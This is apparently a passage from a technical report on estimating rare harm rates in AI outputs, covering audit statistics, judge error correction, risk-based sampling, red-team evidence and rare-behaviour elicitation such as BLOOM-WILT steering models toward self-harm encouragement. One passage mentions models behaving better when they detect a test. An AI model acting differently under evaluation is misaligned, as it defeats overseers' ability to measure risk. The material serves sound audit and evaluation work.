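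A milder version of the same error occurs when some harms are harder to detect than others. Suppose each of two audits independently recognises 80% of 100 easy cases and 20% of 100 difficult ones. Each finds 100 cases, and 68 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 147 instead of 200, and each audit seems to have a detection rate of 68% instead of the true 50% (calculated here).

False alarms push the estimate up. If nobody had confirmed the flags in the first example and each list had gained ten false alarms, none shared, the estimate would have risen from 100 to 167 (calculated here). *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives the exact size of the error when one list is complete and correct. In that case, if only half of the other list's entries are right, the estimate is twice the true number.

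Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016), in *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*, simulated 5,000 cases of a disease and three surveillance systems that each detected some of them. They made the systems depend on one another in realistic ways, for example by having hospitals refer 40% of their cases to a reference centre. They then tested five methods for estimating the total number of cases, and each was biased in at least one scenario. In the most complex scenario, methods that allowed one detection to affect the next came within 20 to 30% of the true total.

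AI audits often have referrals too. If a model judge reads only the outputs that a classifier has flagged, everything the judge finds is already on the classifier's list. The formula then gives exactly the number that the classifier found, as if the classifier had missed nothing (derived here).

For the two readers in the ordering-agent study, the formula estimates a total of 15 or 16 real defects, and together they had found 15 (calculated here). That would be reassuring only if the defects one reader missed were unrelated to those the other missed.

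Theodoro (2026) used the method in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from every log. The test system replayed recorded agent sessions and kept a complete list of actions, which the estimate did not use. Two of the sources were logs that lost records when the relays carrying them shut down. The third was the final state of the system, which showed many of the agents' changes.

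With all three sources, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting those as failures lowers the rate to 90%. With only the two logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outages affected both logs. Runs had between 316 and 353 actions, and the two-log estimate was on average 54 too low.

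The estimate can fail without warning. In a separate simulation, Theodoro made logs lose a fifth more records of actions that were not visible in the final state. The share of intervals containing the true number fell to 19%, but the intervals were barely wider than before.

So a second audit is most useful if it works differently from the first. For example, if the first uses a judge that reads transcripts, the second could compare database records. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because it takes a third to check whether two are dependent. Even a third audit cannot reveal harms that all three miss.

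### Latent class models

Capture-recapture requires somebody to confirm which flags are right. When nobody can do so with certainty, an auditor can use a latent class model, which estimates the error rates of several tests from how often they agree. Each output's true status is called "latent" because nobody observes it. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) traces the basic model to Hui and Walter in 1980. Enøe and colleagues described its use for animal tests in 2000.

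The method needs data that provide at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. When two judges read the same outputs, each output falls into one of four groups, depending on which judges flag it. The four shares add up to 1, so they provide only three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns: the harm rate and each judge's detection rate and specificity.

Hui and Walter solved this by adding a second population with a different harm rate. As long as each test has the same error rates in both populations, this adds three numbers but only one unknown, for a total of six numbers and six unknowns. The table shows an invented example with 10,000 outputs from each of two topics.

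| | Topic A | Topic B |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges flag | 482 | 50 |
| Only judge 1 flags | 408 | 129 |
| Only judge 2 flags | 298 | 208 |
| Neither flags | 8,812 | 9,613 |

These counts fit harm rates of 10% and 1%, detection rates of 0.8 and 0.6, and specificities of 0.99 and 0.98. They fit equally well a second solution in which 90% and 99% of outputs are harmful and the judges mostly flag harmless ones (calculated here). The auditor can rule out the second solution by assuming that each judge flags harmful outputs more often than harmless ones.

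The model also assumes that the judges' errors are independent. Among harmful outputs, one judge missing an output must not change the probability that the other misses it, and the same must hold for false alarms on harmless outputs. Suppose instead that both judges always miss the same fifth of harmful outputs and that judge 1 detects 90% of the rest. The model then classifies the outputs in that fifth as harmless and estimates judge 1's detection rate at 90%, when it is about 72% (derived here). The model still fits the counts perfectly, so collecting more data would not reveal the error.

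Even with a single population, three judges provide seven numbers from which to estimate seven unknowns. With three or more judges, analysts can also use models that allow for some dependence between them, but a harmful output still looks harmless if no judge recognises the harm.

A judge asked several times about the same item tends to repeat its mistakes, so its verdicts can't be treated like those of several judges. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) offers a latent class model for repeated verdicts that allows for this correlation. Its method requires only that the judge accept good items more often than bad ones. The smallest language model in the study barely met this requirement on one benchmark, where it accepted 79% of the bad items, so a majority vote of its verdicts would usually be wrong on those items.

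When harms are rare, the model's estimates of the detection rates depend heavily on a few outputs. If the harm rates in the example were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, both judges together would flag about seven outputs in topic A and two or three in topic B (calculated here).

### From a flagged share to a harm rate

If an audit raises too many flags for people to confirm, the auditor can correct the total instead. Rogan and Gladen published the usual formula in 1978, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain how to derive it. Let F be the share of outputs that the audit flags. These are the harmful outputs it recognises plus the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

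F = pr + (1 − q)(1 − r)

Collecting the terms with r gives F = r(p + q − 1) + (1 − q), and therefore

r = (F + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

The numerator is the share of outputs flagged minus the share that would be flagged if every output were harmless. For example, if a judge with a detection rate of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.999 flags 12 of 10,000 outputs, the formula gives a harm rate of about 1 in 4,000.

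If the judge flags only eight, the estimated harm rate is about minus 1 in 4,000, which is impossible. A harmless log would produce ten false alarms on average, so the formula gives a negative rate whenever there are fewer than ten flags. This can happen by chance even if both error rates are correct. The estimate is also sensitive to small errors in the specificity. If the true specificity is 0.9992, the 12 flags give a harm rate of 1 in 2,000, twice the original estimate (calculated here).

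The formula is not useful after a clean audit. If people check every flag and count only those they confirm, q is 1 and the formula becomes r = F/p. With no confirmed flags, r is zero whether the detection rate is 0.9 or 0.001. The usual standard error is also zero, which makes the result look completely certain (derived here). A clean audit needs an upper bound on r instead.

In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) in an East African health study tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the sensitivity (0.941) and specificity (0.969) found in a separate study of the test lowers the estimate to 2.4%. But the standard error of the corrected estimate is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. About 80% of the variance (calculated here) comes from uncertainty in the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one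 of whom tested positive.

AI researchers have run into the same problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) studies language models that recommend products that are not in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak. The denominator, p + q − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often. When J is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the estimated harm rate by ten percentage points.

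### Intervals for model judges, and an alternative

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapted the Rogan-Gladen correction to model judges and added confidence intervals that allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the correction with prediction-powered inference (PPI), which does not need the error rates.

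In PPI, the judge labels everything and people label a random subset. The auditor takes the share of outputs the judge flagged and subtracts the average amount by which the judge overstated harm in the subset. PPI++, a refinement, starts from the harm rate that people found in the subset, then adjusts it if the judge flagged a larger or smaller share of the remaining outputs than of the subset. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse, so with a very poor judge the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

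Chen and colleagues tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two AI answers. They used 414 to 494 votes for each of three pairs of models, but gave the methods only 10% of these human votes. The Rogan-Gladen 90% intervals for the share of votes a model won were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which makes them practically useless. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true share about as often as they should. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and the Rogan-Gladen correction does worst with weak judges.

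These results do not carry over directly to rare harms. The vote shares were close to 50%, and the study's simulations covered only rates from 10 to 90%. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, a random subset of 200 outputs contains no harm 98% of the time, in which case PPI++ estimates the harm rate as zero (derived here).

PPI can still save a lot of reading. Suppose harms occur at that rate, a judge detects 80% of them, people confirm its flags, and it reads a very large log. To estimate the harm rate with a standard error one-fifth the size of the rate, people would need to label about 50,000 random outputs, compared with 250,000 without the judge (calculated here). They need to label random outputs because that is the only way to find the harms the judge misses.

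### Error rates that change between populations

An auditor who measures error rates on one set of outputs and uses them on another assumes that they are the same for both. If p and q are fixed, the auditor can measure them on a test set that is half harmful, even though real harms are rare. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied the balance of good and bad answers in its labelled set and found almost no bias in the Rogan-Gladen estimates. Its own method, which estimates the expected human rating for each judge score, was off by up to 14 percentage points. The prevalence effect makes this shortcut less reliable for human reviewers.

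The assumption fails if the cases differ in difficulty. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) measured judges' error rates on a full benchmark and used them to correct results for parts of it, most of which were easier than the whole. Of the 35 corrected accuracies, 30 were above 100%. The mistake was obvious there, but a harm rate that is wrong by a factor of five can still look plausible.

Researchers often cannot check whether rates measured on a test set hold for other material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether different reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points. In a test set built around AI reviews, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study then applied these rates to pairs of human reviews, a step it describes as plausible but untested.

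Reusing error rates is especially risky when comparing models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the uncorrected verdicts of two judges put it 12 to 13 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points for one judge and 22 for the other, and both 95% intervals excluded zero.

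The correction made things worse because the judges were much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. One judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. PPI++ used separate human labels for each model and put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points. In mathematics, the models were nearly tied and the judges' J did not clearly differ between them, but the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind. An auditor who compares a new version of a chatbot with the old one therefore needs fresh labels for the new version.

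A judge's error rate can also vary with the type of prompt. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) asked six models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, and used an automatic scorer to detect made-up claims. The scorer seemed accurate overall, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six types of prompt. These rates are rough because there were 48 responses per type, and the reference labels came from another language model instead of people.

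The unequal errors may have created a false effect. In the scorer's labels, models made unsupported claims 9.3 percentage points more often when the user expressed confidence in their knowledge than when the user neutrally asked them to reconsider. The reference labels showed a rise of only 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Crayton also corrected another comparison using separate error rates for each prompt and found a rise of 3.2 points, with an interval from -14.6 to +19.7.

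A test set of deliberately difficult cases can instead understate a scorer's accuracy. For the neutral prompt, 67% of the scorer's flags were correct in a sample that Crayton had weighted towards difficult responses, compared with 96% in a representative sample.

Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, note that analysts can choose which property to treat as stable. The Rogan-Gladen correction holds p and q fixed. Analysts can instead hold fixed the shares of flagged and passed outputs that are harmful. The choice can greatly change the estimate. Suppose the harm rate last month was 1%, with p at 0.8 and q at 0.99, so the judge flagged 1.8% of outputs. This month it flags twice that share. The harm rate is now 3.3% if p and q have not changed, but 1.8% if the harmful shares of flagged and passed outputs have not changed (calculated here).

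Which quantities to treat as stable depends on why the flags increased. If users are requesting more of the same harmful material, p and q are probably more stable. If users are having more conversations on a sensitive topic that the judge often flags, and these conversations are no more harmful than before, the harmful share of flags may be more stable. Wu and Resnick found that the choice matters less when the classifier is more accurate. An auditor who cannot tell why the flags increased would have to label some of this month's outputs.

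### A floor combined with a clean audit

Planted outputs are usually the most practical way to set a floor on p, because they do not depend on finding rare harms first. Suppose an audit catches all 30 planted outputs and finds no real harm among 3,000 others. The 30 catches give a floor of 0.905, so the upper bound on the harm rate is 3/(3,000 × 0.905), or about 1 in 900. The floor and the calculation from the clean audit each have up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the guaranteed confidence in this bound is only 90%.

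The table shows the bounds from 3,000 clean outputs at 95% confidence overall, with 97.5% for each part (calculated here).

| Planted outputs caught | Floor on the detection rate | Bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.69 | 1 in 560 |
| 28 of 30 | 0.78 | 1 in 630 |
| 30 of 30 | 0.88 | 1 in 720 |
| 100 of 100 | 0.96 | 1 in 780 |

Planting more than about 30 harmful outputs of the same kinds does little to tighten the bound. Reading another 3,000 real outputs without finding harm would tighten it from 1 in 720 to 1 in 1,440. Additional planted outputs are more useful if they cover other kinds of harm.

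The bound covers only harms that the audit detects at least as easily as the planted ones. An auditor who planted leaked passwords and dangerous medical advice can say that harms like these probably occur in fewer than 1 in 720 outputs. But if nobody planted an example of an agent deleting files without permission, the auditor has no floor on the detection rate for that harm, so the clean audit sets no limit on how often it happened in the same log.

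## Choosing which outputs to inspect

An auditor who reads a random sample mostly reads harmless outputs. If the auditor knows which kinds of output are more often harmful, they can find more harms with the same effort by reading more of those. For example, Claude conversations about relationships had moderate or severe problems at least eight times as often as those about software. But the sample then contains a larger share of risky outputs than the log does, so the auditor has to correct for this before estimating a harm rate.

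### Testing the farms most likely to be infected

Veterinarians call this approach risk-based surveillance. *Concepts for risk-based surveillance in the field of veterinary medicine* (Stärk, Regula and colleagues, 2006) describes how officials used it to look for BSE. They grouped cattle by age and by whether the animals had gone to normal or emergency slaughter or died on the farm, then concentrated on the groups where they expected more disease.

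This still counts as probability sampling, because officials draw animals at random within each group and can calculate every animal's chance of selection. But as Stärk and colleagues point out, other studies have to establish which groups are riskier. The raw results are also biased. Prattley (2009), in *Risk-based surveillance in animal health*, developed a model that corrects for this bias in BSE testing by combining the results from four groups of cattle with data on the age structure of the national herd.

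Swiss veterinarians have calculated how much testing the approach can save. Switzerland has to show with 99% confidence that fewer than 0.2% of its cattle farms have infectious bovine rhinotracheitis, a viral disease. Blickenstorfer, Schwermer and colleagues (2011), in *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling*, identified five risk factors, such as importing cattle or lying close to the border, and asked 15 experts how much each one raises the risk. An ordinary random survey would need 2,259 farms. Their design needs 1,241, in two parts:

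- a random sample of 1,158 farms, which has a 90% chance of detecting the disease at the target rate
- 83 farms from the highest-risk groups, which according to the model also have a 90% chance.

The chance that both parts miss the disease is 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the experts were completely wrong about the risk factors, the random part alone would still give the survey at least a 90% chance of detecting the disease. For a second disease, enzootic bovine leucosis, the experts gave lower risks, and the number of farms to survey fell by less, from 2,243 to 1,750.

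The Swiss blood tests detect more than 99% of infected animals, so the main uncertainty is about the risk factors. An AI auditor who copied the design would have to account for an unknown detection rate in both parts of it.

Risk estimates have a margin of error. *Using Auxiliary Information to Improve Wildlife Disease Surveillance* (Heisey, Jennelle and colleagues, 2014) covers surveys for chronic wasting disease, a brain disease of deer, in areas where nobody has found it yet. In Colorado, where the disease is present, 40 of 111 sick-looking female deer tested positive, compared with 313 of 10,046 adult males shot by hunters. Testing one sick-looking female provides as much evidence as testing about 14 hunted males. Allowing for uncertainty lowers this only to 13.5, so testing 22 sick-looking females can replace testing 297 hunted males.

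The adjustment was much larger for fawns, whose weight fell from 0.03 to 0.006 because only one of 999 had tested positive. Heisey and colleagues found that a weight's reliability depends mainly on the number of infected animals behind it and very little on the number tested. An AI auditor who has confirmed only one or two harmful outputs on a topic therefore has little basis for a risk weight, even after reading thousands. One precaution is to report results under more than one assumption. In *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)*, for example, European analysts calculated the chance of detection assuming that high-risk deer were either two or five times as likely to be infected as the others.

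### How Pinterest samples by risk

Pinterest, an image-sharing website, has used risk-based sampling every day for more than a year to measure the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. An image seen by a million people therefore counts for more than one seen by ten. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system.

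First, the company's existing safety models give each item a risk score. The item's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (risk score + ε)

where ε is a small positive number that keeps every item's chance above zero. Items without a score get the day's median. The system then draws a random sample using these chances, and a language model labels each sampled item according to a written policy. The risk score plays no part in the label.

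The last step corrects for the uneven sampling by dividing each item's contribution by its chance of selection. If one item was ten times as likely to be drawn as another, it gets a tenth of the weight. For AI outputs, which usually have one reader each, the estimated harm rate would be

r = Σ(yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(1/πᵢ)

where πᵢ is the selection chance of sampled output i, and yᵢ is 1 if the label is "harmful" and 0 otherwise.

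In three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. An outdated risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the score in a simulation, the confidence interval widened by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate.

Favouring risky items too strongly can make the estimate less precise. In the same simulation, raising the ordinary risk score to the fourth power increased the share of violations in the sample from 1.9% to 20%, but made the confidence interval almost three times as wide because a few low-risk items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

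#### A worked example with two groups

Suppose a log contains a million outputs, and a risk score puts 10,000 of them in a high-risk group. That group contains 500 harmful outputs (5%), and the other 990,000 outputs contain 99 (1 in 10,000). The auditor can read 3,000 outputs, and we assume for now that they recognize every harmful output they read. The table, calculated for this report, compares three ways of dividing the reading between the two groups.

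| Outputs read (high-risk, low-risk) | Harmful outputs found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the whole log | 1.8 | 450 |
| 1,500 and 1,500 | 75 | 260 |
| 541 and 2,459 | 27 | 220 |

In the second row, harmful outputs make up 2.5% of the sample, about 42 times their share of the log. To correct for this, the auditor counts each high-risk output as 6.7 outputs (10,000/1,500) and each low-risk one as 660 (990,000/1,500). The 75 harmful outputs in the high-risk sample then count as about 500. The low-risk sample usually contains no harmful outputs, so the estimate for the whole log is usually about 500. About one time in seven, the low-risk sample contains at least one, and the estimate rises to 1,160 or more. The average estimate over many samples is 599, the correct total.

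The allocation in the third row gives the most precise estimate, though it finds far fewer harms than the second. More than 80% of the reading goes to the low-risk group, where each harmful output found or missed has a large effect on the total. An auditor who wants examples to show developers should read only high-risk outputs, but an auditor who wants to estimate the harm rate should also read low-risk ones.

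If all 1,500 low-risk outputs inspected are harmless, then by the rule of three, up to 1 in 500 of the low-risk group could still be harmful, or about 1,980 outputs. This is four times the number in the high-risk group.

#### When the risk score and the labeller share a blind spot

Weighting corrects for how the auditor chose the outputs but not for harms that the labeller misses. Suppose the log contains another 1,000 harmful outputs of a kind that the labeller never recognises. The estimate would still be about 599, although the true total would be 1,599.

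Whether anyone notices these harmful outputs depends on the risk score. If the score puts them in the high-risk group, a sample of 1,500 from that group contains about 150 of them, and an expert who rereads the outputs that the labeller passed will find about one in every ten. If the score also misses this kind of harm, they are in the low-risk group, where they make up only about 1 in 1,000 outputs. The expert then has to reread about a hundred times as many outputs to find one, and has a 22% chance of finding none even after rereading a full sample of 1,500 (all figures calculated here).

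Pinterest's labeller is separate from the models that produce the risk scores, which helps, but they can still miss the same things. People also check a random part of each day's sample. Dobi and colleagues draw these checks with the same selection chances as the main sample, so that they can estimate the labeller's error rates for what users see. Items with low risk scores are therefore rare among the checks too, and harms that both the labeller and the risk models miss could go unnoticed for a long time.

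The choice of labeller also matters. In one policy area, Claude Opus 4.6's detection rate was 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points above. Dobi and colleagues worry more about false flags than misses, because false flags can make a very low rate look many times too high, whereas misses can at most reduce the measured rate to zero. That makes sense for tracking a trend, but misses are worse for an auditor who needs an upper limit on harm.

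### How far a clean result can shift belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a test without any harmful outputs should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two possible harm rates, r and half of r. A clean result is more likely under the lower rate, by a factor of

[(1 − r/2) / (1 − r)]^m ≈ e^(mr/2)

for m independent trials. This factor multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate. If the two rates seemed equally likely beforehand, a factor of 2 makes the lower one twice as likely as the higher one.

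To get a factor of 2, mr/2 must equal ln 2, so r is about 1.39/m. Kaur treats 100,000 trials as the most anyone can feasibly run, so the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. If the higher rate is below that, a clean result cannot double the odds.

Kaur's harm rate is the rate at which the test registers harm, which in an audit is pr rather than r. If the detection rate is the same under both possibilities, the boundary becomes

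r ≈ 1.39 / (mp)

With a detection rate of 0.2, it rises to about 7 in 100,000 (derived here). The next table shows how much a low detection rate weakens a clean result. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The factors for a detection rate of 0.2 and for 100,000 trials were calculated here.

| Clean trials | Rates compared | Factor if p = 1 | Factor if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
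| 520 | 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 | 13.7 | 1.7 |
| 520 | 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 | 148 | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Kaur concludes that current benchmarks can provide a lot of evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones. When harm is common, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure. At a rate of 1 in 100, about five of the 520 AdvBench prompts should produce harm, so finding only one is evidence of a lower rate.

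The factor needed depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two rates seem equally likely at first, the factor has to be 100. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean trials when the higher rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000. With a detection rate of 0.2, the 92,097 trials become about 460,000 (this report's calculation).

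The ceiling of 100,000 trials is the weakest part of the argument. It may be realistic for tests that need careful preparation, but Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day. A million clean outputs would move the boundary to 1.4 in a million if the audit missed nothing.

Running more trials does not help if they differ from real use. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Without a further assumption, a clean result on such prompts does not establish an upper limit on the harm rate in ordinary use. The benchmarks may be closer to deliberate attacks, which the real queries did not represent.

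The reported numbers must also refer to the same unit. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 had given a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the report does not include the number of bad responses. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that led to at least one bad response, but not the share of responses that were bad, which is closer to what users experience.

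### Tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones

A test can also provide strong evidence with very few trials. Suppose a team of experts spends a week trying to make a model produce something harmful, which AI developers call red teaming. In Kaur's example, the team would succeed 90% of the time with an unsafe model and 10% of the time with an acceptable one. If it fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of

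(1 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.9) = 9

A benchmark comparing harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same.

A team's failure can be weak evidence that a model is acceptable even if the team usually succeeds with unsafe models. If it succeeds with 90% of unsafe models but also with 85% of acceptable ones, a failure raises the odds that the model is acceptable by a factor of only 1.5. Five independent failures raise them by a factor of 7.6, which is still less than one failure by the first team. If both success rates were 90%, a failure would not change the odds. Developers usually publish only how often their attacks succeed, so readers can't tell how well the attacks distinguish acceptable models from unsafe ones.

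Kaur counts the whole week as one trial because each attempt builds on the last. Treating a hundred attempts as independent trials would greatly overstate the evidence. The natural way to measure the team's success rate against unsafe models is to have it test a model that has the problem, much as auditors plant harmful outputs. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. If the model under test behaves better when it detects a test, the measured rate will overstate the team's chance of success against it.

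The same reasoning explains why a high-risk group is useful. In the two-group example, suppose a safer version of the model would produce half as much harm in both groups. If an auditor reads 100 high-risk outputs and finds them all harmless, the odds in favour of the safer version rise by a factor of 13. The same increase would require about 8,700 harmless outputs from the whole log (calculated here). But if the versions differed only in their low-risk outputs, the 100 high-risk ones would provide no evidence either way.

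### Searching for rare behaviour

Auditors can use one AI model to try to provoke harm in another, instead of waiting for harm to appear in a log. The tool BLOOM does this from a short description of a behaviour. An auditor model invents scenarios, plays the user in each conversation, and scores from 0 to 10 how strongly the other model showed the behaviour.

Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, made the search more efficient in two ways. The auditor model now learns from earlier attempts and changes its approach. The tool also tilts the tested model's choice of words towards those it would choose if instructed to show the behaviour. At each step it adds two sets of log-probabilities:

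log P(word | conversation) + β × log P(word | conversation and instruction to misbehave)

A larger β tilts the model more strongly towards the behaviour. A minimum probability rules out words that the untilted model would hardly ever choose, which keeps the replies fairly natural.

Skapars and Manino tested four small models on eight behaviours, including dangerous medical advice, encouragement of self-harm and, as a harmless control, an obsession with goblins. With the same computing time, BLOOM-WILT scored higher than BLOOM in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. For self-harm encouragement by the model Qwen3.5-4B, the average score rose from 51% to 100% of the maximum. BLOOM-WILT also found several conversations with the maximum score in every combination.

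Qwen3.5-4B's 100% for encouraging self-harm is an average score for 100 conversations in scenarios designed to provoke the behaviour. For each scenario, the tool kept one of several attempts, largely because it scored well. The 100% therefore does not mean that the model encourages self-harm in every conversation. Skapars and Manino say that the scores measure how readily they can elicit a behaviour rather than how often it occurs in practice.

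In one experiment, they counted how many ordinary replies BLOOM had to sample to match the score of a single tilted reply. The number ranged from 11 to 898. For Qwen3.5-4B, tilting raised the scores for political bias and self-harm encouragement by similar amounts, 48 and 44 points, but matching one tilted reply took 63 ordinary replies for political bias and 898 for self-harm encouragement.

The conversations could give an auditor harmful outputs to plant, which are otherwise hard to find. However, the search keeps conversations that its judge scores highly. If the audit uses the same judge, it will flag nearly all of them, and the measured detection rate will be too high.

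#### From examples to probabilities

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes between finding a failure and estimating its probability. Direct sampling can do both but is slow. According to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), a reliable estimate for an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 may take about a million samples. Its method saves effort by concentrating on partly written replies that seem likely to lead to the event.

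Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used a correction similar to Pinterest's. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely, sampled from the altered model, and multiplied each harmful reply by

P(reply | original model) / P(reply | altered model)

A reply that the altered model is 50 times as likely to give as the original model counts as a fiftieth of a reply. The average over all samples estimates the original model's chance of a harmful reply. This method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

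Each of these probabilities applies to a single request. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of the request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. To estimate a harm rate in use, an auditor would also need to know what users ask and how often. The correction requires that the altered model can produce every harmful reply that the original can. Mixing in some of the original model ensures this in principle, but the estimate will still miss any harm that neither version produces during sampling.

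Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate probabilities across many artificially generated prompts. With as few as 200 evaluations, their method can estimate how often a model produces extremely long replies. They warn against reading the results as rates in actual use, because generating the prompts differently changes the probabilities.

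Researchers can also extrapolate from a suitable sample of requests to a much larger number. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper from Anthropic and its collaborators, measures the probability of harm for each request in a sample and how the highest probability rises as the sample grows. It uses this trend to predict which behaviours would appear with up to a thousand times as many requests.

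### When can testers conclude that a capability is absent?

Developers and regulators often want to know whether a model is unable to do something dangerous, such as help to make a weapon, but no finite number of failed attempts can prove that it is. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) instead asks whether the model's success rate is below a stated threshold, which testers can answer. The paper applies its tests to published evaluations and finds that several widely cited claims that a capability was absent rested on too few trials for the thresholds they implied.

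If every attempt fails, the rule of three applies, and testers need about 3,000 attempts to conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one attempt succeeds, they need about 4,740 attempts in total to reach the same conclusion (calculated here).

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a sequential test, in which testers update the evidence after each attempt and stop once it is strong enough to show that the capability is present or absent. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average. Testers have to set the stopping rule in advance, because extending an ordinary test each time it failed to show absence would give the model extra chances to pass by luck.

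Testing for many capabilities at once creates a similar problem, because each test could wrongly conclude that a capability is absent. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the tests. With 20 capabilities, each test is allowed a 0.25% chance, which doubles the number of failed attempts required to about 6,000 per capability (calculated here).

Attempts at one kind of task may also provide little evidence about another. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML) studies when tests on some tasks can support a claim about a whole family of them. In one of its settings, the number of tests required depends on how much the testing environments vary.

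As in any audit, testers need more attempts when graders miss some successes. If graders recognise only a fifth of the model's successes, testers need about 30,000 attempts graded as failures for each of the 20 capabilities (calculated here).
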